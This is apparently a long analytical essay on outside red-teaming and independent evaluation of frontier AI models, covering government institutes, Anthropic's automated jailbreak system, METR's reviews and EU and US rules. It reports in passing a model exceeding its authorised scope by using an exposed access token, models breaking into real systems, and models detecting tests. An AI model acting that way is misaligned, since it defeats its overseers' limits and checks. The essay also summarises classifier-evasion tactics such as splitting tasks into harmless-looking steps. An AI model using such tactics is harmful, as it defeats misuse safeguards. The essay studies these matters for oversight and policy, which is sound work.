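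OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two security flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT agent. The testers combined them with an attack that hijacked the agent, and the combination worked about half the time. It could let an intruder control the computer systems available to the agent in that session and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of CAISI's report. The attack required knowledge of both ordinary software security and how to mislead a language model, so a team specialising in only one could easily have missed it.

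The companies chose which findings to publish, in posts that also promoted their partnerships with the institutes. They did not report how many of the same flaws their own staff would have found with a few more weeks. Readers therefore can't tell from the posts how much safer the outside testers made the products. Still, two well-funded companies had missed serious weaknesses, including, in Anthropic's case, some in safeguards already in use.

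The institutes have continued to find problems since then, for example with UK AISI's automated jailbreak generator. UK AISI's testers have also found problems with how models behave. In a cybersecurity exercise, GPT-5.6 Sol was authorised to attack only a simulated network, but it used an access token that another company's agent had left exposed on the internet. OpenAI reports that the institute had not explicitly told the agents how they could use the open internet, which may have contributed. This finding is about the model's judgement under unclear instructions, so it can't be used to assess the safeguards that customers face.

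Governments also have expertise that companies cannot easily hire. Someone judging whether a model has given accurate help with a nuclear weapon may need classified information, and may not be allowed to tell the company which part of the answer was right. A private red team might therefore not recognise its most dangerous result.

Even specialists with rare expertise do not always reach a clear answer. Anthropic's *Strategic warning for AI risk* reports that when the company asked leading biodefence specialists to test Claude 3.7 Sonnet, some saw improvements in its knowledge of weapons work while others stressed its critical mistakes. In a small controlled study, novices with the model did somewhat better than those without it, but even the best plan contained errors that would have made it fail. The experts could identify what was wrong with an answer, but measuring how much the model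 helped required a comparison between groups.

There is less evidence that outsiders feel less pressure to approve a model. Holden Karnofsky has described the pressure inside Anthropic to find that models lacked dangerous capabilities, and UK AISI doesn't lose revenue if a launch is late. But outside testers may depend on a company for payment or access, and insiders sometimes publish results that embarrass their employer, as in Anthropic's account of Anvil.

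### Anthropic's automated system against its bounty hunters

Anthropic's Anvil runs many independent copies of Claude, each of which attacks a protected model, studies the response and tries again. Researchers can give Anvil initial ideas, such as spreading a request over several messages or writing it in another language. Anthropic built Anvil to outdo all its bounty participants combined, and hoped such a system would eventually help it stay ahead of state-backed attackers.

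Anthropic compared Anvil with the bounties it ran against its biological-weapons classifiers between April 20 and September 11, 2026. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026), it made 24 comparisons, one for each combination of eight bounty questions and three generations of classifiers. In each, it compared Anvil's best jailbreak with the best one submitted by a person. Anvil won 23 and tied one. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks to months.

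For the same number of requests, Anvil's jailbreaks were more severe on average, according to 智东西, so its advantage did not come only from sending more requests. Anthropic also compared three of Anvil's universal jailbreaks with the two best candidates from the latest bounty, and Anvil's were worse for the defender both on average and in the worst case.

These results are impressive, but the 24 pairs are not independent, because the same eight questions appear three times and successive classifiers from one company probably share weaknesses. The human effort was also limited. Participants in one of the bounties spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks, about eleven weeks' work for one full-time person. They found a high-severity jailbreak for one of the eight questions and weaker ones for three others. A state with a large team could spend far more time. The goal had also covered chemical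 weapons, but the published comparison was with bounties on biological weapons.

Anvil may also have had better information. Anthropic's previous automated system could go back to an earlier point in a conversation and try something else, but it lacked Anvil's tools for probing the classifiers' scores. An attacker can use these scores to see whether a rejected request came close to succeeding, which a customer can't tell from a refusal alone. This makes Anvil better at finding weaknesses, but it also means that its speed is not a direct estimate of how fast a criminal would work.

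To compare the methods used by people and by Anvil, Anthropic had Claude sort samples of their attacks into 54 types of strategy.

| Who used the strategy | Number of types |
|---|---|
| Both people and Anvil | 30 |
| People only | 18 |
| Anvil only | 6 |

The bounty hunters had therefore used 48 of the 54 types, and Anvil had used 36. Both had used 30 of the types, and Anvil got the higher average score on 21 of those. The strategies that only Anvil used had a median score of 0.65, compared with 0.38 for those that only the bounty hunters used. So Anvil was better at carrying out attacks, but the bounty hunters tried a wider range of them.

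If Anthropic had relied on Anvil alone, a third of the known types would have been missing from these samples. Some might have turned up in a larger sample, and Claude might have split or merged types differently from a human analyst. The lower median suggests that the missing strategies were mostly weaker, but it doesn't show how effective the best of the 18 was, and an attacker needs only one that works. What people discover can also help improve later versions of Anvil. Anthropic's *Challenges in red teaming AI systems* had already described a process of this kind, in which experts explore a problem by hand and their findings become the basis for automated tests.

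### What counted as a win in cybersecurity

Anthropic also compared Anvil with outside cybersecurity specialists. The testers had to get a protected model to carry out an attack in a simulated environment without setting off its classifiers. The comparison covered 24 combinations of six tasks and four ways of reaching a model. The specialists attempted 22 and reported success in 11. Anvil succeeded in all 24 and took between half an hour and three and a half hours to find its first successful attack, according to 智东西.

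Anthropic reviewed the specialists' 11 successes and found that nine had relied on a second model, with weak safeguards or none, to write or run some of the code. It did not accept those nine because its rules required the protected model to perform every step itself.

A real attacker would not follow that rule, though it is reasonable if the aim is to measure one product's safeguards. An attacker who gets half the work from Claude and the rest from an unprotected model has still completed the attack. The specialists may have been imitating criminals more faithfully than Anvil was, and Anthropic counted this against them. A red team with its own idea of how attacks happen can expose gaps in the test as well as in the product.

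The results also matter for choosing the criterion a model must pass. Two outside teams spent more than 225 hours and sent more than 42,000 requests without finding a universal jailbreak for Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5, so both models would have passed if that were the only criterion. But Anvil, working on one task at a time, could get a protected Opus 5 to complete the great majority of the cybersecurity tasks. It mostly divided each task into steps that looked harmless, or reworded a request until the classifiers let it through.

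The safeguards still raised the number of messages needed by a factor of up to 28, and most tasks that had taken between 100 and 1,000 messages now took between 1,000 and 10,000. As internal red teams get better, a rule that forbids any successful attack will become almost impossible to meet. Developers will learn more from how much effort an attack takes, which Anvil is well suited to measure.

### Whether automation replaces outsiders

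Anvil makes some outside work less valuable, because a company gains little by paying people to spend weeks on attacks that its own system can perform in an afternoon. In a test of extracting a model's hidden reasoning, human specialists sent about 102,200 requests before their first substantial success, while Anvil needed 435. The worst leaks each found were about equally serious.

But outside teams can automate their attacks too. Franco (2026), of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, used an open-source toolkit to attack three Anthropic models with 7,826 different harmful requests and four families of jailbreaks. Automation lets a small outside team cover a range of subjects that would once have required hundreds of people.

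It also lets outsiders run the same attacks against several companies' products. FAR.AI did this for its *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which covers cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. It set a minimal standard based on jailbreaks that are already easy to obtain, and found that several leading models did not meet it. A company could test its rivals in the same way, but customers would have reason to doubt the ranking if that company came first.

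People still have to decide what an automated system should look for. People wrote Anvil's eight questions and decided what made an answer dangerous. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that automated assessments are broad and repeatable but poor at representing the back-and-forth of real misuse. This criticism applies less to Anvil, which adapts to each response, than to a fixed list of questions. But testing with Anvil still doesn't involve a novice trying to follow the model's instructions in a laboratory, misunderstanding one and coming back for help.

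Microsoft's internal red team had reached a similar view by January 2025, in *Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*. It found that automation helped it cover more risks, but that people were still needed to decide which risks mattered and to judge harms that required specialist or cultural knowledge. It also found that simple attacks often worked, so a team that concentrated on sophisticated ones could miss an obvious route into a product. Automated attackers have improved greatly since then, and Anvil now does much of the inventive work that once required a person, but the advice about having people choose which risks matter has held up better.

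### Finding flaws and being believed

If Anvil attacked a new model for a week and found nothing serious, Anthropic's staff would learn a good deal, because they know how strong Anvil is and can read what it tried. A customer or a government would know only that a company had tested its own product with its own tool and was satisfied. Outsiders would have little reason to doubt Anthropic if it published a severe flaw that Anvil had found, since companies seldom exaggerate their own failures. Outside confirmation is therefore most valuable when testing finds nothing serious, which is also when a company wants to release the model.

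Anthropic set the goal, built the system, judged the results and declared the goal complete. Its account is more credible because it is detailed and includes facts that count against its own safeguards. But Anthropic itself decided that the internal findings were "more substantial in aggregate" than those from the bounties.

An outsider couldn't easily repeat the work with a public version of Claude. When Anthropic switched on the safeguards for the model Anvil used as its attacker, the safeguards blocked 97 percent of the red-teaming sessions, 85 percent of them at the first request. An independent team would need Anthropic to provide an unprotected model, or would have to build its attacker from another model. Criminals may also be able to build an attacker from another model. According to Anthropic, GLM-5.3, a model with strong hacking abilities, came out without meaningful safeguards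 against misuse. Anvil generally gets stronger as the model behind it does, so attackers with better unprotected models could build better versions of their own.

Anthropic seems to accept that its own investigations won't satisfy everyone. After its models broke into real systems, it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had begun an analysis and planned an independent review by METR. It has since committed to embedding outside evaluators with deeper access than they usually get. In *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026), Microsoft called for combining companies' own tests with those of qualified third parties and, for the most serious risks, governments. It wants outside scrutiny to increase with risk, so an ordinary update would need less review than the most capable new model.

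An outside team with limited time would probably learn more by checking Anvil than by competing with it. It could read the transcripts to see which kinds of attack were missing, then spend its time on those. It could check whether the scoring rules had excluded something a criminal would do, such as using a second model. It could also have someone secretly weaken a classifier in a known way before Anvil attacked it. If Anvil consistently found the planted flaws, a week in which it found nothing would be much better evidence that the safeguards were strong.

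## What makes an evaluator independent

An outside check on a developer's red-teaming adds credibility only if the developer couldn't have steered it towards a favourable answer. Suppose the electricity company wants such a check on its website assistant and has two offers. One is from a consultancy that also maintains the company's billing system. The company would choose what the consultancy tests, give it three days and keep the report private. The other is from a university group with its own grant, which would choose its own tests, take two months and publish the results. Both testers are external, so knowing that a tester is external doesn't help customers decide which one to believe.

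### Seven questions that "external" leaves open

- Who pays the evaluator? One that hopes for another contract has a reason not to disappoint the client.
- Who chooses it? A company that can pick any of ten evaluators can pick the mildest.
- Who sets the questions? An honest answer to an easy question can make a dangerous model look safe.
- How much access and time does it get? Even a fearless evaluator can't report a flaw it had no chance to find.
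- Who may publish the results? If the company can suppress a report, the public may hear only the good news.
- What personal ties exist? People find it harder to criticise the work of a friend or a former colleague.
- Does a bad finding have consequences? If the release goes ahead whatever the evaluator reports, the testing isn't a condition of release.

An evaluator can do well on some of these questions and badly on others. A volunteer may have access only to a public chat window, while an employee who can read every internal record may own shares in the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) combines several of the questions in its requirements. It asks for expertise in how tests can go wrong and for independence, which includes holding no equity in the company under evaluation.

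### How much an evaluator can see

| Access | What the evaluator can do | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary queries | Send requests as a customer would | What the model could do without safeguards |
| Models with safeguards off | Measure dangerous capabilities directly | Why the model behaves as it does |
| Raw reasoning and internal activity | Look for signs that the model recognises a test or conceals something | How the company uses and monitors the model |
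| Internal records and interviews | Compare the company's public account with its own documents | Anything the evaluator doesn't know to ask for |
| Employee-like access | Search internal systems, follow training and talk to staff | Material that the company restricts even among staff |

METR has worked at most of these levels across different projects. For METR's October 2025 review of a report on sabotage risk, Anthropic gave it internal documents, answered its questions in writing and let it interview key employees. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), four companies gave it their most capable internal models, the models' raw reasoning and non-public facts about how the companies used and monitored AI.

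Because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, Apollo Research argued in May 2026 that external evaluators need "white-box" access, which lets them examine a model's inner workings as well as its answers.

Records can reveal problems that no test of the model would. In August 2026, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic came across a set that its own search for break-ins had missed. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), that set contained the fourth incident, which involved Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic found the incident itself, but might not have if it hadn't been preparing the material for METR.

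Developers have good reason to limit outsiders' access, since secrets are more likely to leak when more people can reach them. METR disclosed in its *Updates* in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. To limit the damage from a leak, METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and restricts the most sensitive to small groups within the organisation.

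Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that an evaluator may also have to hide its test questions from the developer. A developer that knew the questions could fix those cases without fixing the underlying weakness. Keeping a test private may be harder when the evaluator works inside the company on the company's equipment.

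### Too little time before release

External reviewers' access before a release has ranged from none to more than 20 working days. In a short review, an evaluator can still find a flaw but can say little about the flaws it missed. This limitation applied to both FAR.AI, which spent 40 hours on ChatGPT agent in 2025, and Apollo Research, which spent three days on GPT-6 Astra in 2026.

In June 2026, METR tested Claude Mythos 5 using ordinary programming access and a minimal set of 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly establish the upper limit of the model's abilities. Mythos 5 did too well for the tasks to show that limit, solving some that no public model METR had tested had solved. Based partly on a small amount of extra evidence from Anthropic, METR judged that the model probably couldn't reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. It added that a more confident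 assessment would require more time, more evaluations and more information from Anthropic.

*Evaluation Awareness*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, says that Apollo Research, METR and the US government's CAISI all lack the time and model access they need for rigorous testing. A shortage of time can also compromise an evaluator's independence, and a rule about money won't prevent this. The developer sets the launch date and decides when to hand over the model, so it can limit what an evaluator finds without interfering with the evaluation itself.

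One remedy is to separate the evaluation from the launch. METR designed its Frontier Risk Report to assess companies periodically, whether or not they were about to release anything. METR has also tested companies' internal defences in three-week exercises. In the second of these, published in October 2026, a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, attacked the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. They found several new vulnerabilities, but three weeks would not have been enough to show that there were no others.

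### Anthropic's rules for reviewers

Anthropic's current scaling policy has unusually specific rules for choosing an outside reviewer, but they apply to reviews of its Risk Reports, not to red teams in general. A reviewer must have significant experience testing for dangerous capabilities and understand how such tests can mislead. It must also have reasons to be candid, so Anthropic would rule out, for example, a team whose income and reputation come entirely from working for AI developers.

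The rules on conflicts of interest are stricter. Neither the reviewing organisation, nor the individuals doing the review, nor anyone above them in their organisation's reporting chain may have a financial interest in Anthropic. None of these people may share a home or have a family or romantic relationship with anyone at Anthropic. The rules do not list friendships or former jobs as conflicts.

Anthropic selects the reviewer, but since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the company's directors, has had to approve the choice. The Trust can also request a review of all or part of any Risk Report, even when the policy does not require one. These powers are a useful check on a company that might prefer an uncritical reviewer or no review, although the Trust can only accept or reject the candidates Anthropic proposes.

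The reviewer sees the whole report except what Anthropic must withhold to comply with the law or protect its legal rights. If several reviewers share the work, at least one of them must see each section. Reviewers assess the evidence and reasoning, state where they disagree, recommend ways to reduce the risk and judge whether the public version leaves out too much. They must protect confidential information but may otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

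These terms are good for a critic, but the timing makes it hard for a reviewer to stop a release. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve a report before it goes to the board and the Trust, and Anthropic then has a week to share it with the reviewer. If the board received a report on February 1, the reviewer would have it by February 8, and Anthropic would ask for public comments by March 10. By then the models in the report might have been on sale for months. Anthropic would like reviews to finish before the board and the Trust consider a report, and may require this later.

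### Whether outside review is now compulsory

Unless the Trust requests one, a full external review is compulsory only when a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted". A model is highly capable if Anthropic has concluded that it crosses the company's threshold for automated AI research. A report is significantly redacted if someone reading only the public version could not meaningfully judge whether they agreed with its conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Trust can decide that a report is significantly redacted.

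The first condition has probably held since November 2026, when Anthropic reportedly activated part of its policy. Techkoll, citing the research-administration organisation CASRAI, reports that by November 10 Anthropic had changed the filing for its stock-market listing from saying that the company "may imminently meet" its threshold for greatly accelerated AI development to saying that it "has met" it. This evidence is third-hand, but it points to the threshold that makes a model highly capable.

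The second condition depends on the next report, which is due by the end of February 2027 because the last one appeared in August. If that report covers the models that crossed the threshold and leaves out important evidence, Anthropic must have it reviewed. A compulsory review seems likely, because the company would probably struggle to describe its automated research convincingly without relying on details it wants to keep from competitors.

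The duty to get an external review still has gaps. The policy doesn't require one for a separate analysis of a new model that Anthropic publishes between Risk Reports. Reviewers also can't overrule the two executives who make the decision. And the first condition depends on Anthropic's own conclusion that it has crossed the threshold, so if the company were slow to recognise this, the review requirement would also take effect late.

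### What METR found in the August report

METR's review of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report shows that last gap in practice. METR examined the sections on misaligned models and on automated research, and published its conclusions in October and November. It broadly agreed with Anthropic about the level of risk, but it was much less satisfied with the evidence and doubted that the company had been right about the threshold.

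In their October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low in July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

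This review came out five days after Anthropic announced METR's embedded access, but it is not evidence of what that access can achieve, because METR had agreed to do the review earlier and its staff worked only from the internal version of the report. Even so, the internal version contained examples, left out of the public one, that led Jurkovic and colleagues to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

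The November work is a better test of deep access. METR read the private report along with extensive other internal data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed what METR called Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Anthropic and METR disagreed partly about how to describe a number close to two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the August report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had significantly sped up its research but had not doubled its pace. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated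 that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The exact factor matters because a doubling in the pace of AI progress is one of the two ways to cross Anthropic's threshold for automated research. Anthropic also wrote the definition of that threshold, and on July 8, a week before the date METR's review addressed, it clarified that the threshold would not count as crossed if AI tools were merely offsetting a slowdown from other causes. Anthropic said the threshold had proved hard to define, which is believable, but an evaluator who measures a company against its own definition has to follow that definition when the company changes it.

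METR published its own estimate on the same day, which Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarises as Anthropic developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. Readers can do little to check the estimate. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and warned that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

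On paper, the terms of the October review gave METR less independence than those of the November one. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review or redacted any part of it, but it asked only for small changes, and METR's conclusions did not change. In November METR had much deeper access, and Anthropic removed far more. An evaluator that learns more of a company's secrets will often be able to publish a smaller share of what it knows, whatever its contract says about a veto.

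### Four evaluators and the same questions

| | METR's six staff at Anthropic | Accenture at Anthropic | Government institute, by agreement | Anthropic employee with shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Donors; developers give free use of models but no cash | Accenture and Anthropic both invest | Taxpayers | Anthropic |
| Who chooses | Anthropic | Anthropic | The government picks the testers; the company decides whether to admit them | Anthropic |
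| Who sets the questions | METR, within a role that Anthropic described | The partners | The institute, in agreement with the company | Managers |
| Access and time | Similar to Anthropic's own risk assessors; continuing | Comparable to an employee's; planned over years | Varies by model, and can be none | Potentially the deepest; continuing |
| Who may publish | METR, after redactions in agreed categories | Not settled | The institute, within limits of secrecy | Mostly the company |
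| Ties | Some staff have strong social ties to developers' employees | A large commercial partnership | Depends on the individuals | Colleagues, salary and shares |
| Effect of a bad finding | Publicity | Not specified | Publicity, and whatever powers the law gives | A complaint that can reach the board |

METR's arrangement with Anthropic began in October 2026. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the six evaluators have access comparable to an employee's and can publish without the company's consent. However, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require redactions in predefined categories of sensitive information and decides whether a passage belongs in one. The promise that evaluators can publish without consent would be much stronger if an outside arbitrator ruled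 on disputed passages.

Accenture is a consulting firm that helps businesses adopt AI. Its specialist AI business, Faculty, will evaluate and red-team Anthropic's models, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Anthropic says in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that each side expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. That could pay for many more testers than a non-profit can employ, and Accenture is large enough to survive losing Anthropic's goodwill.

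But Accenture also makes money from Claude. In December 2025 Anthropic announced that the two firms were forming a joint business group. About 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on Claude, and tens of thousands of Accenture developers would get Anthropic's coding tool. The firms also agreed to invest together in a centre inside Accenture for designing new products with Claude. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and Accenture Team to Help Businesses Deploy AI* quotes Anthropic calling the deal "our largest ever deployment".

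If Faculty found a flaw serious enough to hold back a Claude model, the delay could hurt another part of its parent company, Accenture. Anthropic's rules for reviewers don't define "financial interest," so it is unclear whether this would count as one. The rules also may not apply if Accenture red-teams models without formally reviewing a Risk Report. Even if Faculty's testers do excellent work, a clean result from them would deserve more caution than one from a team with no commercial stake in the model.

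A government institute has no sales to protect, but one that tests models by agreement depends on the developer for access. Anthropic, for example, released Claude Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to UK AISI. The institute may hesitate to challenge a developer over one model for fear of losing access to the next. Its government may also want to attract AI companies, or may prefer to keep an embarrassing finding secret.

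Employees have the weakest claim to independence but may be the best placed to notice a problem. Anthropic's shares were due to start trading in November 2026, so an employee who holds some could see their value fall after a critical report. The policy gives staff some protection. At least 200 employees see each final Risk Report without redactions, staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and non-disparagement agreements must not prevent them from raising safety concerns.

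Companies can also make internal criticism public. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* with an internal review by two named colleagues and an external review by METR, so readers could compare what insiders and outsiders thought of the same argument. A point on which both sets of reviewers agreed was more credible than one made by either alone, because the internal reviewers had more context and METR had less stake in the outcome.

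### Gyges's case against METR

In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators, whom he compared to the supervisors who work inside banks. He named METR as an example. In a reply published soon afterwards, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the blogger SE Gyges (2026) argues that METR can't fill this role because it is not independent, it has too few staff and Anthropic can take away any authority it has.

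Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR also works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges notes that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have to step aside, and that one whose managers had such a history might have to as well. Anthropic's rules are looser because they don't mention past relationships or friendships.

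The financial argument concerns free model access and a grant. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models for research, which can be worth millions of dollars. Gyges doesn't suspect METR of misusing this access, but doesn't consider an organisation that accepts it independent. METR also received a $10 million grant through a RAND programme. The programme's money came from Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work whose main backers have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei.

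Gyges suspects that the funder always meant the money for METR but admits having no proof. A donor this many steps away has much less influence over an evaluator than a client does. METR also raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it could probably survive without any one grant of that size. Free access to models is harder to replace, because METR can't study a developer's unreleased systems without the developer's help.

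METR's published reviews are the best reply to both arguments. In May 2026 METR concluded that Anthropic's February Risk Report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. It released its original review along with an updated one and explained the differences between them. The October and November reviews were critical too. An evaluator that mainly wanted to please Anthropic is unlikely to have written any of them. We can't tell from these reviews how much harsher an evaluator without personal ties to Anthropic might have been, but they are better evidence of METR's independence than a list of those ties.

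Gyges is right about the staffing numbers. METR told the press that it had about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Six people can't watch everything Anthropic does, and if that is their job, their presence could give the public false comfort. But they can investigate a few important questions thoroughly, as METR did with the pace of research. Some tasks are too large for any human team. When Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts for break-ins, it used Claude to review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged. Evaluators who rely on the company's own tools for such work need some way to check that those tools aren't missing things.

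Gyges treats the lack of authority as the least important objection, but it is the hardest to answer. Anthropic can end METR's access, and METR can't block a release or fine anyone, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisors and they can penalise it. METR's staff will know this when they decide how hard to push. Bad publicity is a real penalty for a company that sells itself on safety, and it would follow if Anthropic threw METR out after a critical report. But a company that badly wanted to release a dangerous model might accept the embarrassment. Companies have pledged under the White House accord on superintelligence to use outside evaluators, which could make it harder to back out if someone enforces the pledges.

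METR has previously denied that it audits companies or provides meaningful oversight of them, so some of the criticism should be directed at Amodei's comparison. Gyges also blames METR for not correcting the comparison, and suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest publicly. Such a review would be inexpensive and would settle some questions that METR's good reputation and Gyges's suspicions can't.

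### Showing the evidence or vouching for it

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving a personal view, took a different approach later that month in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). Cotra doubts that evaluators are ready to verify anything, because companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to prove or disprove. Cotra would rather evaluators produce evidence and publish as much of it as possible. Other scientists could then see which evaluators were competent and tough, and companies would find it harder to get away with hiring friendly ones.

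Cotra wasn't answering Gyges directly, but this partly answers Gyges's objections. If people who distrust METR because of its friendships could examine the evidence themselves, they would have to trust METR not to lie, but they wouldn't have to trust its judgement. METR came fairly close to this standard in its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, where it published a description of its methods but not its prompts or code. Its November assessment of Anthropic fell well short because most of the best evidence was missing. Outsiders had to rely on METR's judgement, and Gyges's objections are strongest in such cases.

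Apollo Research argues that an independent evaluator can study sensitive material inside a company and report only the conclusions, which supports the company's claims without exposing its secrets. Financial auditors often work this way, and for some evidence there may be no alternative. But people trust an auditor's signature because of professional rules, liability and a long record of audits that went right or wrong, and AI evaluators have little of this so far. Apollo Research says this arrangement works only if outside assessment becomes normal across several developers, so that evaluators don't depend on a single willing company.

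Disclosure could also be limited to a second evaluator with no connection to the first, who would read the redacted evidence and say whether they reached the same conclusion. Anthropic's policy already lets several reviewers share a Risk Report, but they may divide up the sections, in which case nobody checks anybody else's work. Giving at least the most disputed section to two teams would cost more and create another possible leak, but it would test an evaluator's judgement without revealing the evidence to competitors.

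### Standards for evaluators

When Anthropic announced the Accenture partnership, it acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include leading AI developers, also calls outside assessment relatively undeveloped. It sees this work as complementing companies' internal safety processes, not replacing them.

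Two proposals are meant to fill the gap. The AI Evaluator Forum's standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for a third-party evaluator's independence, its access and the transparency of its work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which range from time-limited audits of a system to continuous verification that could withstand attempts to deceive the auditor.

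Minimum conditions help a reader dismiss an evaluation that was never likely to find anything, such as one where the company controlled both the questions and the report. Among evaluations that meet those conditions, assurance levels show how much confidence each one deserves. They would make it harder for a company to use the same word for a three-day test and a year inside its offices. But a high level of access doesn't remove a conflict of interest, because an embedded team could watch a company continuously and still be reluctant to criticise it.

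Standards also need to cover the tests themselves. At a conference on the day Anthropic announced METR's access, Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, argued that evaluators need the right expertise as well as access, and that inconsistent methods make their results hard to compare. Solaiman also pointed out that the software around a model can change what it achieves, so two honest evaluators could reach different conclusions about the same model because one had built better tools for it. Hugging Face was by then discussing evaluation work with Anthropic.

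Funding may be the hardest part to standardise. Evaluators have a reason to keep developers happy if developers pay them, and critics will ask where donors' wealth came from if donors pay instead. A levy on all developers, with a separate body assigning the evaluators, would weaken both objections, but no single company can set up such a system. Anthropic has given itself until December 15, 2026 to propose how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

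## What governments require before release

Governments began by asking developers for promises. In July 2023, seven American companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised the White House they would red-team their models before release, partly with independent experts. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies from several countries agreed to set thresholds for severe risks and not to deploy a model whose risks they couldn't keep below those thresholds. They promised only to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate", and neither agreement carried penalties.

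### Four duties

A government can require a developer to test a model, to have outsiders test it, to disclose what testing took place, or to get permission before releasing it. A developer can meet any one of these requirements without meeting the others. For example, the electricity company could red-team its assistant for a month and publish nothing, or it could do no red-teaming and truthfully disclose that. A regulator could also approve the assistant after reading a two-page summary.

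In Europe, the main instruments are Article 55 of the EU's AI Act and the accompanying code of practice. In the United States, they are state laws in California and New York, a June 2026 executive order, and an accord that AI companies signed at the White House that September.

| Instrument | Test | Have outsiders test | Disclose | Get permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Yes, including adversarial testing | No | To the EU's AI Office | No, but the European Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
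| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | Yes | Yes, with two exceptions | To the AI Office, with some public summaries | No |
| California's SB 53 | Only as the developer's own framework provides | No, but the developer must describe how it uses outsiders | Publicly, by the time of release | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | Much as in California | Much as in California | Much as in California | No |
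| Executive order of June 2026 | No | Voluntary access for the government | No known duty | No, according to the order |
| White House accord | A pledge to monitor models | A pledge that outsiders will check the company's controls | To a committee of the board | No |

Only the EU's code commits developers to having outsiders test the model itself before release. None of the six formally requires a government's permission, although the US government has shown that it can take a model off the market.

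### Europe's duty to red-team

Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model is presumed to have systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The developer must evaluate such a model with state-of-the-art methods, including "conducting and documenting adversarial testing" to find and reduce systemic risks. This duty has applied since August 2025. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce it with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

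Article 55 of the EU AI Act doesn't specify how long the testing must last or what result is good enough. Under the Act's preamble, evaluation should take place particularly before a model first goes on the market, and the testers may be internal or external. A developer could therefore comply using only its own staff.

The safety and security chapter of the July 2025 Code of Practice is more demanding. Signing it is voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they comply with the Act, while other developers must show this by other adequate means. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only this chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

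Signatories must assess a model's systemic risks before putting it on the market. The chapter names four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. They must test what the model can do and how people might get around its safeguards. They must also have independent external evaluators test it, unless one of two exceptions applies.

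One exception is for a model that is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as one that has already been through the full process. This spares developers from repeating the work for a minor update. But the developer makes the comparison, so whether outsiders get to test the model depends on the developer's own test results.

The other exception applies if the developer has looked early enough and still can't find a qualified evaluator. The code's example of an adequate search is a public call that stays open for 20 business days. The developer may then proceed without one, but must account for the extra uncertainty when it judges whether the risk is acceptable.

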